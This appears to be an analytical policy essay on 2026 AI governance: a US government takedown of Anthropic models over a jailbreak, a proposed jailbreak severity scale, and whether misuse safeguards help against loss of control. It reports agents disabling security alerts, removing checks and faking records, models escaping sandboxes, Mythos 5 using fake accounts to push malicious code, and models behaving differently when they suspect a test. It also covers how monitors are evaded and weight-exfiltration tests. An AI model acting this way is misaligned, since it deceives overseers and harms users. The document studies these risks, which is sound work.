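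Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

1. It will give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, let them test the safeguards too, and assign technical staff to help.
2. It will tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
3. It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
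4. It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary security standard.

Some of these commitments continued nearly two years of existing cooperation, but together they go well beyond repairing one bypass. The Atlantic Council reports that Lutnick's final letter recorded promises to look for security risks, coordinate on future models and report malicious activity. It adds that the two sides negotiated these terms in private, which leaves the next company with no clear guidance. Anthropic had commercial reasons to accept the terms. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors would worry about a government that could switch off its products at will.

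### A severity score for jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to rate jailbreaks. It drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores.

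The table applies the criteria to Amazon's bypass. Anthropic's tests settle the first row if one accepts them. The other three rows are rough estimates based on public information.

| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Help beyond what existing tools and models provide | Zero, on Anthropic's tests |
| Breadth | One technique works for many targets and kinds of attack | Low: several flaws, but a narrow range of tasks |
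| Ease of weaponisation | Little skill or effort needed to turn the technique into an attack | Low to moderate: Luta Security describes several manual steps |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Probably high: Anthropic itself called it simple |

Under the draft rules, a zero for capability gain ends the scoring, and the bypass is CJS-0. Without that rule, Anthropic's point that the jailbreak was simple would hurt its case, since a technique that anyone can find scores higher. If Sacks was right and the bypass made a cyberweapon usable, the capability gain could be as high as 4 and the bypass would rank much higher. So nearly all of the disagreement is about whether Fable 5 gave an attacker anything that other tools did not. Two technical teams could investigate that together, which they could not do with the question of whether a jailbreak is "serious".

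They would first have to agree on the comparison. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. At the other end of the scale, a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

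A moving baseline makes sense for software flaws, which lose much of their value to attackers once defenders know about them. But it also lets a careless competitor lower the measured severity of everyone else's jailbreaks by releasing a capable model with weak safeguards. Anthropic's case for its weapons safeguards used a fixed 2023 baseline, so an official who accepted both methods would hold the company to a standard that stays fixed for biology but falls for hacking.

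Anthropic drafted the scale, and the bypass of its own safeguards would score zero on it. The newsletter Resilient Cyber thinks a scale owned by the companies it rates will lack credibility, and would prefer an industry standards group to take it over. (The newsletter's writer is a founding member of one such group's rival scoring project.) *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) supports the scale but warns that developers have an incentive to understate how serious their jailbreaks are. Anthropic's draft lets assessors raise a calculated score but not lower it, which guards against some favouritism, but the score still depends heavily on who judges the capability gain.

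A government could not decide when to take a model offline from a score alone, even a fair one. Software security has a similar problem, and Resilient Cyber notes that CISA no longer bases federal repair deadlines on severity scores, which don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. The Atlantic Council wants the Commerce Department to publish a threshold that separates a fixable bug from a national emergency. Under its proposal, the export-control bureau could restrict a model only after a written finding by CAISI, and emergency orders would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing them. The June order might never have met that test, given what CAISI reportedly thought of Fable 5's original safeguards.

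### Competing explanations

Supporters of the political argument can point to how quickly the dispute ended, with the controls lasting 18 days. The two sides had a specific technique to block, a success rate to measure, and a testing centre inside the department that had issued the order. Sacks had said from the start that the administration wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic patched the jailbreak. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which no classifier could settle, was still in court in November.

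The sequence of events fits this explanation less well. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, yet it came back first. A list of approved organisations apparently made it acceptable, and an official can check such a list far more easily than a classifier. The shutdown also lasted about as long as the "few weeks" that one official had wanted for strengthening the government's defences, so the controls might have ended around then anyway. Personal diplomacy also helped. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that personality differences had fuelled the clash and that several conversations with Lutnick and the national cyber director helped to repair the relationship.

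The safeguards may have given the government a visible failure to punish. Fable 5's large safety margin put some routine defensive work off limits, so getting the model to do that work counted as a "jailbreak". Other models did the same work when asked, but their developers had never promised to block it, so nobody could accuse them of a failed safeguard. On this view, Anthropic got into trouble partly because its rules were stricter than its competitors'.

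Officials had not published a standard, so Anthropic could not know how much failure they would tolerate. It argued that recalling models over a single narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. This concern has some mathematical basis. Resilient Cyber reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every possible attack. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which took a model offline that same month because its safeguards were imperfect.

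But weaker safeguards probably would not have made Anthropic safer. Officials were alarmed by what Mythos could do, and a public version without safeguards would presumably have alarmed them more. Transformer cites an official who said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release of its latest models. Sacks, too, complained mainly that the company had refused to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and much less about the flaw itself, so the order may have been punishment for that refusal.

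The shutdown may have had little to do with the safeguards. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Rasser recalls that the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, had called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex". Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. When Anthropic brought in an outside researcher to assess Amazon's findings, the administration called the researcher a "radical Democrat", according to Axios, which has no bearing on whether the assessment was correct. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

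This evidence shows that some officials disliked Anthropic, but not that dislike caused the order. Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes. The complaint came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. Hegseth did not issue the order, and the department that did lifted it in less than three weeks, which would be unlikely if it had meant to punish the company. Hostility may have had a smaller effect, by making officials less willing to believe Anthropic when it said the bypass was minor. That would still weaken the case that safeguards earn trust, because the company's long record of testing with the government should have counted most when officials were deciding whether to believe it.

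### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

The release of OpenAI's next model offers a rough way to separate these explanations. Officials should have left OpenAI alone if they had acted only out of hostility to Anthropic, since OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration, or if they had acted only on visible failures, since no jailbreak of the new model had been reported.

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. The preview began with around 20 companies on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 returned, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

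OpenAI faced the restriction despite having plenty of evidence about its safeguards. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* calls them the company's most robust yet and reports that OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. In OpenAI's tests on two web browsers, Sol, the strongest version, found some of the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a working one by itself. The most likely reason for restricting both companies is that their models had become very good at hacking and officials wanted to control who used them first.

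Although the concern was not specific to Anthropic, the government treated the two companies differently. OpenAI received a request before launch, while Anthropic received an order after launch that cut off existing customers. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI described its arrangement as voluntary but did not want such a process to become the "long-term default". The government cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the preview began. Timing may explain part of the difference, since OpenAI could see what had happened to a company that said no.

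That possibility is central to the charge that the government had created a licensing system in all but name. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case. In his order of 2 June, the president had disclaimed any compulsory licence, yet within six weeks officials had decided when two companies could release their best models and who could use them first. The think tank, a frequent critic of the administration, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It objects that officials set the terms in secret, without authority from Congress, and could favour their friends. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the same administration, also called the result an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules.

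The administration responds that companies are free to decline. But when a congressman asked what would happen if the next developer did not come forward, Kessler said companies now know that the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A request backed by that threat is not legally a licence, but a developer planning a release would be unwise to treat it very differently. In one respect it is worse than a licence, because licence applicants can usually find out the requirements.

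The lack of requirements became more noticeable after GPT-5.6's full release. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that by early August, researchers had found a universal jailbreak that got Sol to help with cyberattacks. This would almost certainly rank above the narrow bypass in Fable 5 on Anthropic's scale. No order against OpenAI is known to have followed. Officials may have had good reasons not to issue one, such as a quick fix by OpenAI or stronger government defences by then. But without a published standard, other developers can't tell whether the government had changed its view of jailbreaks or was treating some developers' jailbreaks differently.

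## Whether credibility carries over to loss of control

In June 2026, US officials worried about what people might do with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The political argument succeeds only if the credibility a developer earns in such cases also helps later, when the worry is that a model might act against its developer's wishes.

Credibility earned on misuse could carry over to loss of control through methods, institutions or reputation. A developer may be able to use the tools it built against misuse to guard against misbehavior by its own models. Evaluators who already test a company's models for weapons risks can start testing them for misalignment too. Officials might believe a developer's warning about loss of control because its claims about safeguards had turned out to be true.

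### Reusing the methods

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues about misalignment much as a safety case argues about misuse. As in a misuse case, one of its eight claims is about ability, namely that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be good at doing harm covertly. Others are about disposition, such as the claim that the models very probably have no severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has missed. Anthropic also relies on controls, including monitoring, reviews of code changes and sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). It thinks these would probably prevent a catastrophe from most kinds of misalignment, but is less confident about misalignment that is both hidden and pervasive.

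The claims about a model's disposition have no counterpart in a misuse case. A developer can't do much about how many people want to build a weapon, so the misuse safety case by Clymer and colleagues took the number of attempts from a survey of experts. But a developer does train its own model, and can argue that the training left the model with no inclination to attack. Anthropic bases this argument on its experience with earlier models, its work with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour.

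Monitoring carries over to loss of control more directly. Anthropic's controls include blocking classifiers for models it uses internally. These classifiers do much the same job as the ones that screen requests from the public. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on what evaluators could do inside a company, suggests testing whether such classifiers catch misuse and whether monitors that read a model's reasoning catch deception, and an evaluator with enough access could run both tests.

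A weapons classifier looks for dangerous subjects, but a misaligned agent may never mention one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that a user had told not to send Slack messages. The agent interpreted this as including monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. To catch this, a monitor has to compare the action with what the user meant, which is harder than recognising a question about nerve agents.

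Red-teaming for misuse also has an equivalent for loss of control. OpenAI gives AI agents a lot of computing power to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. These agents change the task, observe the response and try again, much as a human red-teamer rewords a prompt. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and making up replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI then tests whether its safeguards would detect and contain the same behaviour.

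A company that has built good misuse safeguards has a head start on some defences against misalignment, but showing an official that those defences are good enough is a different problem.

### When the model recognises the test

A company testing a classifier that blocks weapons requests can hire people to play the attacker, and a chemist can judge whether the answers they extract are dangerous. People can't play the attacker in the same way when the threat is the model itself, and a misaligned model might have a reason to hide what it would do. Good behavior in a test could mean that the model is well aligned or that it is responding to signs of a test.

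Models now very often suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released the model in November 2026, as part of UK AISI's work on how easily monitors could catch a model misbehaving. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

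This does not mean that the model behaved differently in 96% of cases. An office worker may suspect that a strange email is a security drill and report it either way. Similarly, under Anthropic's published principles for Claude, the model may say that it suspects a test but should act as if the consequences could be real.

Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour by Mythos 5.2 in high-stakes situations as low. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes one of the tests. Anthropic put the model through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and the model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2,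 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic says makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

The fall from 39% to 3.1% could therefore reflect better training, better recognition of tests, or both. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they knew someone was evaluating them. It also reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. During a UK AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

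Anthropic has tried to measure how awareness of being tested affects a model's behavior, using tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, these readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The online writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

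The size of the effect matters. Suppose, hypothetically, that testers run 1,000 scenarios and the model behaves perfectly in the 960 where it considers that it may be in a test. The testers can learn how it behaves when it suspects nothing only from the other 40.

| How often the model misbehaves when it suspects nothing | Chance that 40 informative scenarios reveal nothing | Chance that 1,000 informative scenarios reveal nothing |
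|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | 1.5% | Almost zero |
| 1 time in 500 | 92% | 14% |

Testers would still catch a model that misbehaves often but would probably miss one that misbehaves rarely. This calculation is pessimistic, since a model may consider the possibility of a test and then dismiss it.

Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI studied models that reason a lot about how someone is testing or grading them, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. If that pattern holds elsewhere, an official could use alignment tests to compare two models, but should be wary of treating a test score as the rate of misbehaviour in real use.

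Redwood Research, which studies how to control models that may be misaligned, suggests measuring whether a model could fool its testers, using abilities such as detecting a test and working out what the monitors look for. If a model is bad at these, its good behaviour in tests is stronger evidence. This argument is closer to a misuse case because it depends on what a model can do. But models increasingly identify situations as possible tests, which suggests that the argument is getting harder to make.

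Developers are also making their tests more realistic. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic now bases some scenarios on real transcripts from inside the company. OpenAI reruns real conversations using a new model, but another AI model imitates the software tools' responses, and its mistakes can reveal to the new model that it is being tested.

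Monitoring models in use avoids some of these problems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour of an earlier Mythos model appeared only after people inside Anthropic started using it. The institute would rely less on tests before release and more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

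But monitoring is getting harder too. A monitor is often another AI model that reads an agent's actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used UK AISI's tests of unreleased models to track the properties that make this monitoring possible. Many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

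Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "very low", and its tests had supported that rating. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, raised the rating to "low" and attributed the change to its models' behaviour in recently disclosed incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic could tell officials how many hours skilled attackers needed to beat a misuse classifier, but it has no comparable figure for misalignment.

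### Evaluators with inside access

Institutions that help regulators judge misuse safeguards can also help them judge safeguards against loss of control, even when proof that the former work doesn't apply to the latter. An official who can't interpret an alignment test may be able to rely on an evaluator who can, and some evaluators already have access to the models.

Government testing has broadened to include alignment. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes a 2024 test by the American and British institutes that covered biology, hacking, software development and resistance to jailbreaks. By 2026 UK AISI was also testing unreleased models for signs of misalignment, and it had produced *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) after the incident with the fake accounts. The institute had been concerned with loss of control since its creation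 in 2023, so misuse testing doesn't fully explain the change. Still, a body that already receives models before release can add an alignment test more easily than one that first has to negotiate access.

Private evaluators have gone further. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, spent a month in early 2026 assessing the misalignment risk from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave it access to its most capable internal models. METR's later review of Anthropic's August risk assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was more limited because it relied only on Anthropic's own document. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing.

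Anthropic announced much more generous terms on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that a METR team now has access similar to an employee's. The six evaluators have desks, company computers and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment. The evaluators can't see customer data, legally privileged conversations or, in most cases, the design of the models.

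A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive their developers, Transluce builds tools for examining AI behaviour, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside a model.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Its findings, without Anthropic's approval; redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand |
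| SecureBio, at Anthropic | Narrow questions, mainly about biology | Results that Anthropic permits |
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Alignment, safeguards and red-teaming | Terms not settled when announced |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models undermine their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential details, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
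| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Findings, except about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

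Alignment is clearly in scope at both companies, and it is the main subject at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project for a team of six. The team will examine whether training rewards a model for undermining controls, whether tests can provoke the model to do so, whether it has done so when used inside OpenAI, and whether its reasoning would reveal that behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

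OpenAI's terms are much tighter than Anthropic's. In September Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the four groups can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved. Apollo also can't publish what employees reveal unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

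Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI answers that there are no settled standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic also said that there were no settled standards, and no settled way to fund independent evaluators. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, which will buy plenty of expertise but may make it harder for Accenture to look independent.

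Even generous access does not let an official check the evidence. In November METR published a separate study, begun before the new arrangements, estimating that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic removed some of the details behind the estimate, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying "We redacted a lot". He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other companies speed up. An official would have to trust METR, although that is easier than trusting a company to assess itself.

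Misuse safeguards seem to have had little to do with these arrangements. Altman made his promise after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also links the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to accept independent assessment. At Anthropic, METR got the deepest access because of its work on AI agents and misalignment. SecureBio, which works much closer to weapons safeguards, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers and needs permission to publish.

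California's duty to report serious incidents similarly covers some incidents involving misuse and some involving loss of control, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The legislature wrote both dangers into the law from the start, so officials did not have to extend a weapons rule to cover misaligned models.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

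Companies also have internal procedures for stopping a release. In autumn 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over misalignment, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

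This shows that alignment tests can affect a commercial decision despite their weaknesses. A bad result is usually more informative than a good one, because a model that hides its misbehaviour from testers will pass, whereas a failure shows what the model can do under some conditions. OpenAI found that some models behave worse in tests than in real use, so a bad result may overstate the problem, but a company that sees more deception still has good reason to delay while it investigates.

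The decision also required OpenAI to make a sacrifice, so officials can learn more about its motives from it than from a safeguard that required little sacrifice. But they can't easily tell how strict the standard was. OpenAI chose the tests and the pass mark, and a company that wanted to release a similar model could choose easier tests or a lower pass mark. Officials could check whether a company kept a promise not to release any model that fails a published test, provided that an outside evaluator ran the test.

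### Whether officials believe the warnings

Reputation is the most political of the three channels and has the least evidence behind it. The clearest sign that a developer's reputation carries over would be an official acting on its warning about loss of control without being able to verify it, and citing the company's record on safeguards as a reason. There is no known public example of this.

In June, officials did not believe Anthropic when it said the Fable 5 bypass was minor, although their own experts could have checked the claim. If Anthropic's record did not earn it the benefit of the doubt on hacking, it probably did not earn it much on misalignment, where claims are harder to check.

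The White House Accord is more encouraging because it shows the administration was willing to ask for independent assessment. But UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI among the signatories. Those companies have very different records on weapons safeguards, and Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker, so the administration does not seem to have reserved the accord for developers whose safeguards it trusted.

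A poor record on misuse, by contrast, seems to carry over, at least among outside critics. AI Lab Watch called Google DeepMind's plan for misalignment good in the abstract but not credible without more detail, "especially given how DeepMind shared almost no information on security and misuse safeguards". AI Lab Watch considers misuse through a company's own service much easier to prevent than misalignment. If that is right, outsiders have good reason to doubt a company on misalignment when it handles misuse badly, even though handling misuse well would show only that it can solve the easier problem.

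A good record on misuse may still be evidence of honesty. Skill at building weapons classifiers is little evidence that a developer understands its model's motives, but a company that reports its failures accurately in one field may well do so in another. Anthropic has admitted both to successful attacks on its classifiers and to being less sure than before of its models' alignment. An official who has confirmed the first admission has some reason to believe the second. This is probably the best argument that credibility carries over, and it depends more on what a developer admits than on how well its safeguards work.

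A warning about loss of control also invites suspicion that a report on a classifier does not, because it can make the company's product sound powerful or support rules that its smaller competitors would struggle to follow. The developer's conduct can also raise suspicion. On 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* contrasted this appeal with METR's estimate that Anthropic's own progress had doubled in speed, and noted that the company was about to sell shares to the public.

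Wanting everyone to slow down is consistent with refusing to do it alone, and Anthropic had invited METR to make the measurement. But an official deciding how seriously to take Amodei's warning would probably give more weight to the company's speed than to its block rate on chemical weapons questions.

### Where people should put their effort

In the 2025 forum exchange about joining Anthropic's Safeguards team, the reader who favoured work on misalignment argued that developers are closer to a cheap solution for misuse through their own services than to one for misalignment. Even a perfect solution to misuse through these services would leave the danger from stolen models and from open-weight models, which were then perhaps 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. The reader also argued that most of the misuse risk from AI services comes from companies other than Anthropic, and that Anthropic's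 safeguards do not protect those companies' models, whereas research on misalignment might help several companies at once.

Anthropic's side agreed that alignment was extremely important but disputed the last point. It argued that companies copy one another, and a member of the team recalled that Anthropic's work had influenced decisions at Google DeepMind. Anthropic also planned to keep publishing its methods. Three other leading developers adopted safeguards against biological weapons within months, which is consistent with this argument.

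The participant who argued that credibility carries over thought safeguards work might help with misalignment about as much as reasonably thoughtful work on Anthropic's alignment science team, though they did not hold this view strongly. They found it most plausible for someone who chose projects with misalignment in mind. They still guessed that people worried about misalignment should usually prefer the alignment team, unless they were unusually well suited to safeguards. So the two sides disagreed mostly about how valuable safeguards work is as a second choice.

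Developments since then support each side on a different part of the problem. Classifiers, monitoring and access controls now help contain misaligned agents, as the carry-over side expected. But stopping people from using a model to build bombs doesn't require engineers to work out whether the model behaves well only because it detects a test. Researchers have to study that problem directly, and the work is becoming more urgent as models' test awareness grows.

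Another online discussion raised a further objection to the political half of the claim. One participant argued that misuse research matters because governments will regulate only after somebody has demonstrated that models are dangerous. The other agreed about governments but pointed out that this is a reason to test for dangerous abilities. Building safeguards does not demonstrate the danger, and a very good safeguard may even hide it.

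Events in 2026 mostly support this. Officials restricted Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 mainly because of their hacking abilities, and companies let in alignment evaluators after agents had broken into real systems. Neither the officials nor the companies acted because a safeguard had worked well.

However, developers can't rely on demonstrations alone. Demonstrating a dangerous ability may persuade officials to act, but it doesn't show them what to do, and their quickest option may be to take the model offline. A developer with a working safeguard can at least propose an alternative.

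## Whether the focus on misuse narrows what governments call AI safety

Officials can test misuse safeguards, and critics fear that officials will come to treat what they can test as the whole of AI safety. In 2023 President Biden named three abilities that could make an AI model a serious security risk: helping with weapons, helping with hacking, and evading human control. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a review of the most advanced models, selected by hacking ability alone. This change seems to support the critics, but Trump and Biden disagreed about most of AI policy, so it may have had little to do with which dangers are easiest to check.

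### How an agency could lose sight of a danger

A hypothetical new government office is given $10 million a year to test AI models. It hires chemists and hackers because they can write a useful test within months and other agencies already understand their results. The tests work, so the office asks for money to run more of them. A few years later, someone warns that models may be hiding their intentions. Nobody in the office knows how to investigate this, and the managers ask whether they could add a question about it to the hacking test. The office does very little about loss of control, although no official decided that it was unimportant.

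The political scientist James Q. Wilson described in *Bureaucracy* (1989) how an agency's staff develop a shared idea of their central task and give other tasks less energy and money. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom used a mathematical model to show that when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, strong rewards for those tasks draw effort away from the rest. A ministry that judges its testing office by the number of evaluations it completes could similarly draw the office's effort away from its other work.

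Loss of control starts at a disadvantage. In a job advertisement, the AI Security Institute described risk models for AI agents, including those for loss of control, as "far less developed" than the ones for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological weapons. Some developers also explicitly require a danger to be measurable before they fully track it. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it reserved full tracking for dangers that were, among other things, measurable. Biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement qualified. OpenAI put a model's ability to undermine safeguards or replicate itself on a list for further research, but that list also included a misuse risk, nuclear weapons.

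A new name is poor evidence of narrowing, because it may change nothing else. In September 2026 Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* notes that, for now, the new term has the same legal definition as the old one.

Better evidence would be an agency stopping its tests for loss of control, moving staff or money away from it, or dropping it from a definition of AI safety. Even then, a change of government could be responsible. New governments abandon their predecessors' priorities for many reasons, so it matters whether the easily checked dangers stayed on the agenda while the others disappeared. Blaming developers' safeguards in particular would also require showing that they existed before officials changed their focus and, ideally, that someone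 in government cited them.

### The British institute's change of name

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would gain a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and would leave bias and freedom of speech to others.

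Officials presented this as a clarification. In the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security "from the start".

Hogarth was only partly right. The UK government's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, did argue that only governments could run national security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. But according to eWeek, the institute's original goal was to "explore all the risks", from social harms such as bias to humanity losing control of AI.

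The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, objected to the narrower remit. Its associate director, Michael Birtwhistle, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly excluded bias, according to *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* (Say). He accepted that national security was an essential duty, but thought the government might leave a whole range of harms unaddressed, including some it had promised to tackle.

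Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, had a different complaint. Khlaaf expected the renamed institute to pay more attention to military uses of AI, feared that it would approve unsafe systems after superficial checks, and wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. On the day of the name change, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

Neither critic accused the institute of abandoning its work on loss of control, and Kyle had twice made clear that it would not. The letter to the committee ended by warning that risks might come "from the models themselves". In the Munich speech, published as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the institute's scientists wanted to understand, among other subjects, how AI could undermine human control.

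The AI Security Institute kept working on the subject. Its *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, includes autonomous systems among six areas of risk, alongside hacking, criminal misuse and science that could be used for good or harm. Researchers in this area break loss of control down into the abilities a model would need, and write tests for each. They made 50 tasks to find out whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one, the model has to smuggle out a set of weights while doing a legitimate job, without another AI model noticing.

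These tests resemble the institute's hacking tests, as one would expect if new dangers have to fit existing methods. But the researchers also planned to study what models are inclined to do, such as whether they might deliberately do badly in a test or misbehave only after the date when testing would normally have finished. A separate group works on alignment. It describes its subject in the AI Security Institute's *UK AISI’s Alignment Team* as AI systems that could do egregious harm and "are not under human control".

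The AI Security Institute also launched a fund for alignment research in July 2025, with just over £15 million. According to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026, and the institute had chosen 60 projects from more than 800 applications. That averages about £450,000 per project. One recipient, the non-profit LawZero, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language people can read.

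OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also supported the fund. So some of the companies known for misuse safeguards were helping a government study loss of control, although Khlaaf might see this as another industry partnership. The AI Security Institute had planned to take new applications in summer 2026, but later announced on the website of *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year. This could be a small retreat, though the institute still expected to offer other academic grants.

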